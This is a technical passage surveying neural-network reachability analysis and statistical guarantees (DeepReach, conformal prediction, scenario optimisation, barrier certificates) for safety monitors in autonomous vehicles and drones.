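In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) replaced the grid with a network that takes x and t and returns V. Computing correct values of V as training labels would require the solver they wanted to avoid, so they trained the network on the inequality. At a random state and time, the program computes the network's output and its derivatives with respect to the inputs, and inserts them into the left-hand side of the inequality. The result, called the residual, is zero for the true value function, so any other value is an error that training can reduce.

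The derivatives have to be accurate, so Bansal and Tomlin used sine activations, which have smooth derivatives. Most networks use ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, so their output consists of flat pieces and their derivatives jump from one constant to another. On the same problem, networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations had errors about ten times as large as the sine network's.

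The residual alone does not determine V. For example, a constant below every value of l has zero residual everywhere but would mark every state as dangerous. The loss therefore has a second term, the difference between V(x, T) and the exactly known l(x).

Training starts with 10,000 to 60,000 iterations on only this condition at the end of the horizon. The program then adds the residual and spends another 100,000 iterations gradually widening the range of times from T back to the start. It works backward because the value at any moment depends on the values just after it. If the network had learned all times at once, its early values would have depended on later values that were still wrong.

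| Problem | State variables | Training time | Mean squared error against a known solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative position and heading | 3 | 16 hours | 0.00019 |
| The same two vehicles, separate states | 6 | 17 hours | 0.00021 |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 20 hours | – |
| Two cars passing a stranded car | 10 | 25 hours | – |

In the first three problems, a pursuer tries to force a collision within one second. Going from three variables to six added only an hour of training, whereas a grid with 101 points per axis would need a million times as many points. But the two problems describe the same pursuit, so the function to be learned was no more complicated. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general as variables are added.

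For the three-variable problem, the reported difference between the backward set and a grid solution is 0.43 per cent of volume. That figure counts errors in both directions, so it does not measure how many dangerous states the network would mark as safe.

The usual shortcut for the nine-variable problem is to compute a backward set for each pair of vehicles and take the union. DeepReach learned a joint value function instead and found additional dangerous states, in which the pursuer can force the other two vehicles to hit each other even though either could have escaped if it were alone with the pursuer. The evidence is one slice of the set and two simulated encounters, one on each side of its boundary.

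In the ten-variable problem, a car has to steer around a stranded vehicle while another approaches in the opposite lane. The network learned which states allow both cars to reach their goals without a collision, and the controller derived from it made the oncoming car swerve towards the kerb. This computation assumes that the oncoming driver cooperates, so if the driver did not, the set of states labelled safe would include some that are unsafe.

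### An earlier method that learned the controls

*A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2018), published two years before DeepReach, avoids storing V. Its method covers systems whose equations are linear in the controls, including a car controlled by its steering rate rather than its steering angle. In these systems, the best value of each control is always one of its two limits. The method trains a binary classifier to choose between those limits for each control at each time step, working backwards from the end of the horizon. To check whether a state is safe, the program simulates the car from that state with the learned controls.

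Without disturbances, this method can mistake safe states for dangerous ones but never the reverse, even if the classifier is badly trained. If the simulated car reaches its goal without a collision, a safe control exists, because the simulated car used one. This guarantee disappears if the program must also learn the opponent's moves, since a weak opponent makes dangerous states look safe. DeepReach lacks the guarantee even without an opponent, but it needs no simulation at run time.

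For a car-like model with four variables, the classifiers took 30 minutes to train, compared with three days for a fine grid. With two variables, the grid was faster, taking 20 seconds while the classifiers took ten minutes.

### Stronger training signals

A network can violate DeepReach's condition at the end of the horizon, because that condition is only one of two terms in the loss. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, build the condition into the formula:

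V(x, t) = l(x) + (T − t) · O(x, t)

Here O is the network's output. At t = T the factor multiplying O is zero, so V equals l whatever the network returns, and nobody has to choose a weight between two loss terms. Singh and colleagues compared the two designs by the share of the state space that a statistical test could confirm as safe. The share rose from 41 to 61 per cent for a five-variable bicycle model among five obstacles, from 62 to 69 per cent for three aircraft, and from 0.4 to 33 per cent for a landing rocket.

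In the bicycle test, both networks recovered more than 92 per cent of the reference volume before the statistical correction. The correction shifts the entire boundary by an amount that depends on the worst errors, so large errors in a few regions, such as the narrow gaps between obstacles, can remove much of a network's usable set.

The exact condition did not help on a harder problem. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, trained such a network for a seven-variable F1TENTH car on a racetrack. Its output never moved away from l(x), so it marked the car as safe until the car was at the edge of the track. The statistical test could not confirm any of the network's safe set.

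To fix this, they give the network approximate labels from model predictive control. For a random state, the program simulates 100 random control sequences, keeps the best, varies it and repeats this ten times. The label is the smallest distance to the edge along the best run. At this stage a label can hardly be too high, because some control sequence achieved it in simulation, but it can be too low if the search missed a better one.

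The network first learns from the labels alone and then from both the labels and the residual, again moving backwards in time. Each time the horizon grows by 0.2 seconds, the program computes new labels using the values learned so far. If the network marks a state as safe and the simulation does not, the final phase of training penalises that error a hundred times as heavily as other errors.

The test could then confirm 76 per cent of the racing car's state space as safe, at a 99.9 per cent safety rate. A network trained only on labels again scored zero, so both sources of information were necessary. In 30 simulated drives of 25 seconds, the controller always crashed when unfiltered, after 36 m on average, but never crashed when the value function corrected its commands. Computing a safe control took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 39 for running the predictive search during the drive.

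The method assumes that nothing disturbs the car. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) adds an opponent that follows the gradient of the current value function while the program searches for the car's best controls. For a second set of labels, the car follows the gradient and the program searches for the opponent's best actions. The residual still penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, a weakness that *ConDR* (2026) aims to correct. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) extends the training to vehicles for which no formula gives the best control, by searching for it numerically at each training point.

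Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, drop the derivatives. Their method sets each control to its upper and lower limits and compares the values of the resulting next states, much as Rubies-Royo and colleagues did. It splits the horizon into short windows and trains them in reverse order, freezing each window before training the earlier one.

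They returned to the problem of the two cars and the stranded vehicle, with a horizon of eight seconds. From starting positions typical of traffic, the controller brought both cars through in 99.7 per cent of 100,000 simulated runs. DeepReach with predictive labels did so in 2.5 per cent. The convincing pictures from 2020 had therefore not shown that the approach could handle this problem reliably.

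### One network for many roads

When a vehicle drives onto a wet road, its monitor has no time to retrain the network. At 20 m/s, the braking distance rises from about 22 m at a friction coefficient of 0.92 to about 51 m at 0.4.

*Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) treats such a quantity as an extra state variable that never changes. A single training run then covers a range of values, and the monitor enters the current one during the drive. In the paper's two-vehicle example, the variable was the pursued vehicle's maximum turn rate, and the backward set grew as that limit fell. When a simulated fault halved the limit from 5 to 2.5 radians per second, the vehicle using the updated function narrowly escaped, while one still using the old function reacted too late and was hit.

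*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a full-size car near the limit of its grip. The car model has eight variables, including the steering angle and the drive force, and the controls are the rates at which those two change. The network also receives the friction coefficient, between 0.4 and 2.0, and a number that sets how strong a disturbance to allow for. Its description of the road is a set of points one metre apart along both edges, up to 254 m ahead, with positions given relative to the car. Because the network receives the shape of the road rather than the name of a track, it can also work on tracks that were not in its training data.

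The network was trained with the gradient-free method on 27 racing circuits, with a 12-second horizon. During the drive, the program tests 129 possible commands. For each, it predicts the next state, evaluates V there and discards the command if V would fall too fast. It then applies the remaining command closest to the driver's.

In simulation, a deliberately poor controller drove the car off the track in every run without the filter. Adding the filter kept the car on the track in every run, on 11 track shapes not used in training and at six friction levels. The 30 runs at each level can rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. At a friction of 0.92, the car averaged 13.07 m/s with the filter, compared with 13.16 m/s when the networks were retrained on each test track. A network trained only at a friction of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6.

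In all these runs, the network was given the true friction, which a car has to estimate. When the assumed value was wrong by 0.1, the car still stayed on the track. At an error of 0.2 it left the track in about 40 per cent of runs, and at 0.3 in about 90 per cent. Assuming too little grip could also cause failure, because the filter then issued commands that did not suit the car. But overestimating grip was far worse on a slippery surface. With a true friction of 0.72, the car failed in 73 per cent of runs when the assumed value was 0.92, and in 17 per cent when it was 0.52.

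One variant takes the lowest V over a 10 per cent band around the assumed friction. It had no failures in the reported runs, but those runs centred the band on the true friction, so they do not show whether the variant tolerates a larger error.

On a closed test area, a professional driver then tried to force the real car out of a marked corridor 6.8 m wide, at up to 20.8 m/s. The filter altered the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time and kept the car's centre of gravity inside the corridor in every session, though a car 1.8 m wide could still have had 90 cm of bodywork over the line. The tests used only two course shapes and no traffic. The surface was always dry, with a friction coefficient of 0.92, and the assumed coefficient stayed between 0.80 and 1.00, where the simulation had predicted no failures. Sahin and colleagues call the learned set uncertified.

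### When the sign is enough

A sign test works well when a developer can describe the danger in advance with a fixed list of numbers, as with the edges of the road or one other vehicle. In such cases it is fast, and it both accounts for the best evasive manoeuvre and supplies it. It suits busy traffic less well. With five variables per car, a joint function for the ego car and five others would need 30, three times as many as in DeepReach's largest example. A monitor could easily evaluate a two-car function once for each of the other five cars, but it would miss situations in which avoiding one car means hitting another.

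Forward sets are easier to combine, because the monitor can compute one for each vehicle and check them against whatever is on the road. A planner also needs information about which part of the road another car might occupy, and when, so that it can pass behind that car or choose a different gap. The sign of V at the present state doesn't provide this information. To check a planned command, the program must first predict the state the command leads to and evaluate V there, as Sahin and colleagues do.

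Uncertainty about the present state is also harder to handle, because V takes a single state, while a forward set starts from a whole set of possible states. At 10 m/s with a gap of 6.5 m to the stopped car, V is 0.25 m, which counts as safe. But if the gap is uncertain by 0.5 m and the speed by 0.5 m/s, the car might really be 6 m away at 10.5 m/s, where V is −0.89 m. The monitor therefore needs the lowest V over all states the car might be in. Here that is easy to find, because a smaller gap and a higher speed always lower V, but in general it means searching the whole set.

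Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, instead include the uncertainty in the state. Their value function takes as input the estimated position and its covariance, which describes how large the errors are likely to be. The method treats surprising measurements as moves by the opponent. In simulation, this prevented nearly all the collisions that occurred when the filter treated the estimate as exact. However, three uncertain variables add six covariance entries to the state, and the guarantee is a probability for each moment, not for the whole drive.

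## What statistical tests can guarantee about a predicted set

The meaning of a "safe" verdict depends on what the developer has established about the predicted set. If the set is sound, it contains every state the model allows, so after a "safe" verdict no behaviour the model permits leads to a collision within the horizon. If the set has 99 per cent coverage, a randomly drawn trajectory stays inside it with 99 per cent probability. At most one trajectory in a hundred can then both receive a "safe" verdict and end in a collision. The proportion of wrong verdicts among the "safe" ones can be higher. If the monitor reports "safe" in half of all checks, up to one in fifty of those verdicts may be wrong.

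A good test result is a weaker claim, because it describes only the runs in the test. The recall of 0.951 that Fan and colleagues measured at the fifth step is a share of area rather than of trajectories, so the missed area may contain hardly any of the car's actual positions or a large share of them. A conclusion about coverage requires the test on new trajectories described earlier, which Dietrich and colleagues call the holdout method. If 10 out of 1,000 independent trajectories leave the predicted sets, the miss rate is at most 1.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

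A set with high coverage can still miss states that lie far outside it, as the earlier example of the accelerating car showed. Liu and colleagues show that coverage limits this distance if the starting set has no thin parts, the sampling reaches all of it with some minimum density, and neighbouring trajectories do not separate too fast. If sampling is uniform and distances between trajectories grow by at most a factor of e (about 2.7) over the horizon, their bound can guarantee that every reachable state lies within a tenth of the starting set's radius of the prediction. With six state variables, this guarantee requires a miss rate below about one in 26 billion, while with two, one in 3,000 is enough.

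### Choosing a margin by conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction enlarges the predicted sets until they reach a chosen coverage. It requires calibration data, which are trajectories not used in training, but it makes no assumption about the network's accuracy.

Suppose a network predicts five boxes for a car's position, one for every 0.2 seconds. The developer collects 999 further trajectories and runs the network on each. A trajectory's score is the largest distance by which the car is outside its box along either axis at any of the five steps, or zero if the car stays inside all five boxes. For a target of 99 per cent, the developer sorts the scores, takes the 990th smallest and moves every side of every box outwards by that distance. If the distance is 14 cm, the box for one second ahead grows from about 2.4 by 0.85 m in the earlier example to about 2.68 by 1.13 m, which increases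 its area by almost half.

The proof assumes that the 999 trajectories and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. If its rank is 990 or lower, it is no larger than the 990th smallest calibration score, and the car stays inside the enlarged boxes. This happens with probability 990/1,000, and ties can only raise that probability. The proof still holds for a poor network, but its scores are larger, so the boxes are larger too.

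The test guarantees that the new trajectory stays inside all five enlarged boxes with a probability of at least 99 per cent, over the random draw of all 1,000 trajectories, including the new one. This probability is an average over calibration sets, but a developer usually calibrates only once, and the coverage of the resulting boxes may be higher or lower than 99 per cent. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* cites a formula showing that this coverage follows a Beta distribution, which here is Beta(990, 10) if no scores are tied. The table gives the spread in coverage for three sizes of calibration set.

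| Calibration trajectories | Score used as the margin | Coverage in the middle 90% of draws | Chance of coverage below 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | largest | 97.0–99.9% | 37% |
| 999 | 990th smallest | 98.4–99.5% | 46% |
| 9,999 | 9,900th smallest | 98.8–99.2% | 49% |

More calibration data makes a shortfall in coverage smaller but no less likely. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, make the same point with an example of 100 calibration samples and a 95 per cent target, where coverage falls short 43.6 per cent of the time. They therefore use a version of the method that picks a higher score as the margin. With 999 trajectories, taking the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th gives at least 99 per cent coverage with 97 per cent confidence. Guaranteeing 99 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence requires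 at least 299 trajectories, and with exactly 299 the margin is the largest score.

Scoring whole trajectories requires far less calibration data. An earlier method by Hashemi's group calibrated every variable at every step separately and then added up the permitted miss rates. For a drone with 12 variables, 100 time steps and a target of 99.99 per cent, the prediction for each of the 1,200 values may miss only about once in 12 million runs, so the method needs at least 24 million calibration trajectories. With one score per trajectory, Hashemi and colleagues used 20,000.

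A single margin in metres enlarges the box for 0.2 seconds ahead as much as the box for a full second ahead, which makes the early boxes larger than necessary. Huang and colleagues divide each error by its typical size at that time step before taking the maximum, so the margin grows with the horizon. Hashemi and colleagues learn such scaling factors together with the network. They also train the network to reduce the high quantile of the scores that calibration will later use, because a network with a small average error can still make a few very large errors, and those determine the margin.

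### Discarding the worst scenarios

Control engineers use a related method, scenario optimisation. They draw N random samples, called scenarios, and choose the best design that satisfies a constraint in all of them. The theory gives an upper bound on the probability that the design will violate the constraint in a new scenario. They can also discard the k most restrictive scenarios, which allows a better design but weakens the guarantee.

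In the example, the design is a single number, the margin, and the constraint is that it must be at least as large as each trajectory's score. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the scenarios, the miss rate is at most ε, provided that

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The left side is the probability of at most k misses in N trials if the miss rate is exactly ε. If the developer discards the nine largest of 999 scores, the margin is again the 990th smallest. For β = 0.05, the formula gives ε = 1.6 per cent, which matches the lower end of the range in the table.

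*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) explains this match by proving that split conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem with one variable. For n samples and a permitted miss rate α, conformal prediction gives the same margin as discarding the (n + 1)α − 1 largest scores, rounded down. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) also works in the other direction, recovering known scenario bounds from conformal prediction. A later paper, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), extends that direction to designs that discard scenarios.

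Scenario optimisation can also choose the shape of a set, but this requires more scenarios. For a miss rate of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, fitting a single margin takes 299 scenarios if none are discarded. Fitting an ellipse in the plane, which has five adjustable numbers, takes 913.

### Lin and Bansal's tests of learned value functions

Lin and Bansal developed their tests for networks such as DeepReach, which learn a value function rather than a box. A state's learned value may be positive even though the car crashes from there under the learned controller. Their earlier paper, *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), defined an error bound as the highest learned value of any state from which the car crashes under that controller. Every state with a higher value is safe, because the learned controller avoids a collision from there.

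Finding the exact bound would require searching the whole state space, so the 2022 method estimates it. It draws N random states from that space and simulates each one. If any lead to a crash, it sets a threshold at the highest learned value among those states and draws N new states above it. It repeats this, raising the threshold each time, until no state in a batch leads to a crash, which usually takes three or four rounds. If N is at least (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), then with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the states above the final threshold are unsafe.

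In this procedure, a single crash from a state with a high learned value removes every state with a lower value from the set. The 2023 method accepts a set in which some states lead to crashes and uses the formula above to calculate how much these crashes weaken the guarantee. In a problem with three cars and nine state variables, lowering the guaranteed safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent raised the confirmed share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81.

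Lin and Bansal also retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs, weighting errors on the cautious side a thousandth as much as other errors. The table shows the share of the state space they could confirm at 99.99 per cent safety.

| Problem | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

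In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) point out an error in Lin and Bansal's conformal derivation. Conformal prediction requires a developer to fix the permitted miss rate before seeing the data, but Lin and Bansal calculate it from the number of crashes they observe. A correction that allows for every possible number of crashes makes the bound looser. In one comparison with 1,500 test samples, the corrected conformal bound on the miss rate was 2.8 per cent and the holdout bound was 2.3 per cent. Lin and Bansal's formula is identical to the holdout bound, which a developer can calculate after counting the crashes, so their figures remain valid for any set chosen before the samples were drawn.

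The more serious limitation for driving is that the percentages refer to random states in the set marked as safe. A safety filter usually intervenes only when the value is low, and then keeps the car close to the boundary of the safe set. The car can therefore spend much more time near the boundary than random sampling would suggest, and even a small error there can change the value's sign. The simulations also contain no disturbances, which Lin and Bansal leave to future work.

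### Local certificates and calibrated transformers

Testing the region around the vehicle while it is moving can bring the samples closer to the states that matter. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Global to Local* for a simulated race between two drones with twelve state variables in total. Before the race, they simulate pairs of nearby starting states and record how far each pair drifts apart. They then lower the learned values enough to cover that drift, which leaves a cautious region where the learned controller may fly.

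If the drone is outside this region, the program finds the nearest point on the region's boundary and draws a ball around that point. It runs simulations from 158 random states in the ball. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude the failures and tries again. If a whole batch succeeds and the drone is inside the ball, the learned controller stays in control. Otherwise, a slower, model-based controller steers the drone back towards a certified region. Across 500 random starts, this combination had a higher success rate than any alternative in the comparison.

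The certificate is weak. The 158 simulations support a failure rate of at most 10 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. Smith and colleagues chose 10 per cent because a lower rate would have needed too many simulations during flight. By their formula, 1 per cent would take ten times as many. The guarantee covers only the final batch, not the whole procedure of shrinking and retrying. They also state that it applies to states drawn from the ball, not to the states the drone encounters in flight. The local test took 47 milliseconds on average, but a complete control step took 126, longer than the 100 milliseconds between steps.

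Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply conformal prediction to zonotopes in *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees*. They study a linear system with unknown matrices and observe only its noisy outputs. A classical computation gives sound sets if the assumed noise bound holds, but these sets are very large. The researchers shrink them using limits estimated from past trajectories and train a transformer to predict the smaller sets. Even the training labels may therefore leave out reachable outputs, so any guarantee has to come from calibration.

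The score is the smallest amount by which the predicted zonotope must grow in every direction to include the actual output. Computing it requires solving a linear program, but only during calibration. In use, the method adds a fixed box to each prediction. The results for one of three sensor arrangements, with 200 calibration trajectories and a target of 95 per cent, were as follows.

| Average width | First predicted step | Third predicted step |
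|---|---|---|
| Simulated outputs | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Sound sets, known matrices | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Transformer with margin | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Sound sets, unknown matrices | 3.30 | 6.26 |

All the test outputs stayed inside the calibrated sets, but the test included only trajectories whose first five outputs had stayed inside the starting zonotopes. Coverage was 100 per cent against a target of 95, which suggests that the transformer's sets were larger than necessary even before calibration. Because the score cannot be negative, calibration can only enlarge a set or leave it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues still rely on the large sound sets for safety decisions and treat the transformer's sets as a tighter estimate.

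### One per cent on the road

A miss rate of 1 per cent allows up to 180 misses an hour on average at five checks a second, or 18,000 an hour. Few of these would be collisions, because the car would have to leave its box on the side facing an obstacle and travel far enough to hit it. Each check looks a second ahead and the next starts 0.2 seconds later, so the checks overlap and a single swerve can cause several misses.

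A more worrying problem is that, as with random simulation in training, the boxes can have 99 per cent coverage and still miss every case of emergency braking, if it is rare enough in the calibration data. A developer could calibrate on emergency braking alone, which takes at least 99 such trajectories for a 99 per cent target. But the monitor can't detect another driver's emergency braking before it starts, so it would have to use the resulting larger margin all the time.

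If a monitor calibrates its boxes to cover one car in 99 per cent of checks and then applies them to five cars, up to 5 per cent of checks may leave at least one car uncovered. Using the largest excursion among all the cars as the score restores the 99 per cent guarantee but increases the margin.

A much lower miss rate is hard to demonstrate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million independent trials without a failure, since 0.999999 to the power of three million is about 0.05. If one trial fails, the number rises to 4.7 million. Overlapping checks are not independent, so the three million checks a car makes in a week of continuous driving, at five a second, do not count as three million trials. If the developer counts one trial per minute, the test takes 50,000 hours, or almost six years, of continuous driving. At five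 checks a second, a miss rate of one in a million would still mean a miss about every 56 hours.

Simulation can provide three million trials much faster, but the result would apply to the road only if real trajectories followed the same distribution as the simulated ones.

### When driving differs from the calibration data

New roads, different traffic or worn tyres can all change that distribution. Suppose worn tyres make every excursion 50 per cent larger. The margin then covers only trajectories whose original score was at most two thirds of the margin. If 4 per cent of the original scores were above that level, coverage falls from 99 to 96 per cent, and this drop cannot be detected from the calibration data.

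A developer who knows how much more or less likely each trajectory has become can correct for the change by weighting the calibration scores accordingly. That information is rarely available for a new road. Hashemi and colleagues assume only a limit τ on the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. Coverage can then fall by at most τ. To keep 99 per cent coverage when τ is 0.005, their formula uses the 996th smallest of 999 scores instead of the 990th. If τ is 0.01 or more, no finite margin can guarantee 99 per cent.

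In one experiment, the researchers increased the random noise in a two-variable oscillator by 38 per cent, which produced a distance of about 0.21 between the original and new systems. This distance limited the coverage they could aim for, and they chose a target of 77 per cent. Ordinary conformal prediction with that target covered only 57 per cent of the new trajectories, while the robust version covered 96 per cent. They estimated the distance from 300,000 trajectories of each system. A car maker would need a similar amount of data from the new conditions, and with that much data it could recalibrate instead.

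Huang and colleagues reduce the effect of changes in the starting states and the controller, instead of limiting the size of those changes. They fit a model of the motion to data, then use set propagation to pass the whole starting set and all permitted inputs through it. They use calibration only for the difference between the model's forecast and the actual trajectory. A driver who brakes more often than those in the calibration data stays within the permitted inputs, so the change affects the result only through errors in the model. On a linear system with five variables and a nonlinear one with two, average coverage stayed above 99 per cent when the starting states and the controller changed, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage. The method assumes that the distribution of the noise stays the same, so it does not protect against changes such as stronger gusts of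 wind.

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) assumes that the distribution of a model's errors changes gradually from one state and control to the next. It gives more weight to calibration points near the current state and bounds the loss of coverage by the weighted distance to them. A patch of ice would break this assumption, because a car can cross its edge with almost no change in speed, heading or steering.

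A monitor also changes the driving it checks. When it reports danger, the fallback controller brakes, so hard braking becomes more common than in drives recorded without a monitor. Recalibrating on the new drives changes the margin, which changes when the car brakes, so the data are out of date again. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating the margins can invalidate the guarantee for this reason. Its remedy compares the scores that the same random events would produce under the old and new margins, and adjusts the threshold for the difference. A simpler option is to fix the margin first, drive with the monitor on and count the misses, as in the holdout method. The result then applies to driving with that monitor, but any later change to the margin requires a new test.

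## Checking or constraining each prediction

A coverage guarantee holds only while driving resembles the calibration data. Two other approaches depend less on that data. A program can check each prediction against the equations of motion before the monitor uses it, or a developer can design the network so that it cannot make certain errors, whatever its weights.

Proving that a predicted box contains the reachable set would take about as much work as computing the set. Abate and colleagues therefore train a network to predict a barrier certificate, a function that is hard to find but comparatively easy to check.

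### Three conditions and a check by hand

Let X₀ be the set of starting states and x′ = f(x) the equations of motion, with the controls already fixed. A function B of the state is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

```
B(x) ≤ 0            for every x in X₀
B(x) > 0            for every unsafe x
∇B(x) · f(x) < 0    wherever B(x) = 0
```

The expression ∇B(x) · f(x) is the rate at which B changes as the car moves. The car starts where B is zero or negative. To become positive, B would have to rise through zero, but it is falling wherever it equals zero. The car therefore never leaves the set of states where B(x) ≤ 0, so this set over-approximates the reachable tube from X₀ for any horizon. The proof uses no time steps, so no errors accumulate.

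The equation x′ = −x describes a quantity that decays towards zero. Suppose it starts between −1 and 1, and values at or beyond ±2 are unsafe. The function B(x) = x² − 2 meets all three conditions for a barrier certificate. It is at most −1 for the starting states, where x² is at most 1, and at least 2 for the unsafe states, where x² is at least 4. It is zero at x ≈ ±1.41, where it is decreasing at the rate 2x · (−x) = −2x² = −4. The certificate guarantees that the quantity stays between −1.41 and 1.41, which is a looser bound than the true limits of −1 and 1.

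Now suppose the quantity starts between 1 and 2, and values of 0.5 or less are unsafe. The candidate B(x) = (x − 1.5)² − 0.5 is negative on the starting set and positive on the unsafe set, as required. B is zero at x = 2.21 and x = 0.79. As the quantity moves toward zero, B falls at a rate of 3.1 at x = 2.21 but rises at a rate of 1.1 at x = 0.79. The candidate fails because this rise makes x = 0.79 a counterexample.

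### A network that proposes certificates

Abate and colleagues restrict B to polynomials of degree two, which have ten coefficients for a model with three variables. Their network, MetaNN, takes the limits of the starting box as input and outputs the coefficients. The training examples come from FOSSIL, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers. In FOSSIL, a small network generates a candidate certificate and a solver searches for counterexamples. The tool uses these counterexamples to improve the candidate until the solver finds none.

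A single box has many valid certificates. Doubling B, for example, changes its coefficients, but the result still meets all three conditions. If neighbouring boxes had very different coefficients, MetaNN would tend to average them, and the average could fail the check. Abate and colleagues therefore move the box through the state space in small steps and start each FOSSIL search from the previous solution. They also add to the training data by multiplying known coefficients by random factors close to 1 and keeping the altered certificates that still pass the check.

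During the drive, the solver dReal looks for a state that violates one of the conditions. It handles formulas over the real numbers, including those with the sines and cosines found in a car's equations, and covers every state in a region, not just a sample. If it finds no violation, the car carries out the planned command. If it finds one, the program tries a command from a second, safe controller, and if that fails too, the car stops.

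A failed check means only that this certificate does not prove the command safe, and the command may still be safe. A badly trained MetaNN therefore causes false alarms, not missed collisions. Abate and colleagues train MetaNN with the same symmetric L1 loss as Fan and colleagues, but the loss does not compromise safety here.

The driving case study uses a car model with three variables (two coordinates and a heading) and holds the speed and turning rate constant for two seconds at a time. The car's motion does not depend on where it starts, and a left turn mirrors a right turn, so the training data only had to cover starting boxes around the origin and turns to one side. Training on 5,414 certificates took 20 minutes on a laptop's graphics card, and the whole offline phase took ten hours. In 1,000 tests with random starting boxes, 99.5 per cent of MetaNN's certificates were valid.

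Each certificate has to be ready within two seconds, when the next command is due. Without MetaNN, FOSSIL met this deadline in 78 of 100 cases. Some of the others took up to 161 seconds, and three timed out after 200 seconds. With MetaNN, the success rate rose to 99 per cent, and the three cases that had timed out also received valid certificates. Missing the deadline in the remaining 1 per cent would lead to a possibly needless intervention about every 200 seconds.

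Abate and colleagues report that one round of the driving loop took about 0.03 seconds, which would be fast enough for a planner that replans 20 times a second. In the comparison with FOSSIL, extracting and verifying a certificate took less than 0.7 seconds. A car at 10 m/s travels up to 7 m in that time, so the starting box has to be large enough to cover this movement.

In a 20-second simulated drive, the car headed for a target among fixed, box-shaped obstacles. The planned command was unsafe in two of the ten rounds, so the program steered the car away from the obstacle.

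### The working region

A car that keeps driving straight eventually leaves every bounded region, so no bounded set of states with B(x) ≤ 0 could meet the third condition. Abate and colleagues therefore require the conditions only inside a working region. To find this region, the program simulates trajectories from the corners of the starting box and from random points inside it, then draws an octagon around the trajectories. The conditions guarantee that the car stays where B(x) ≤ 0 until it leaves the working region.

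The failed candidate from the example passes if the working region runs only from 0.9 to 2.1, because B is never zero inside that region and the unsafe values lie outside it. But the certificate, though valid, does not rule out unsafe behavior: a quantity that starts at 1 leaves the region after 0.11 seconds and becomes unsafe after 0.69 seconds.

A guarantee for the next two seconds therefore requires a working region that the car cannot leave in that time, and the simulations do not prove that the car will stay inside. They have less to cover than in the earlier example of a driver who brakes and accelerates at will, because the controls are fixed and only the starting state is uncertain. A developer could use a speed limit to prove it, since a car that never exceeds 10 m/s cannot travel more than 20 m in two seconds. But the conditions would then have to hold over a much larger area with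 more obstacles.

The case study's equations, x′ = f(x), also do not account for another driver's choices, and all the obstacles are stationary. Nor does the case study check the last resort, which is stopping. Its model sets the speed directly, so the simulated car can stop instantly, whereas a real car needs distance to brake.

### Subtracting from the distance to obstacles

Derajić, Bouzidi and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments*, constrain the network instead of checking its output. They learn a value function V, whose sign shows whether a collision is still avoidable. The true V never exceeds the present signed distance l to the nearest obstacle, so they write it as

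V(x) = l(x) − R(x), with R(x) ≥ 0.

The program calculates l directly from the obstacles' positions, and the network supplies only R, which its last operation always makes positive. Inside a known obstacle, l is zero or negative, so the predicted V is negative whatever the network's weights are, and the state is never marked as safe. The formula of Singh and colleagues, which makes V exact at the end of the horizon, lacks this property because the term it adds to l can be positive.

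For the stopped car in the earlier example, the correct R is the braking distance, 6.25 m at 10 m/s. If the network returns 5 m, a gap of 5.5 m gives V = 0.5 m, so the monitor reports "safe" although the approaching vehicle can no longer stop in time. If R is close to zero everywhere, the monitor only checks that the vehicle is not already touching something. The design guarantees only that the monitor is at least as cautious as this distance check.

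The residual design also makes learning easier, because the network does not have to reproduce the shapes of the obstacles. After 10 passes through the training data, the network's predicted safe set overlapped the true one as well as the set from a network that learned V directly did after 50. *VertexCBF* (2026) reports a larger effect for networks trained only on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Without the residual design, training on 14 of 15 systems ended with a network that marked every state as unsafe.

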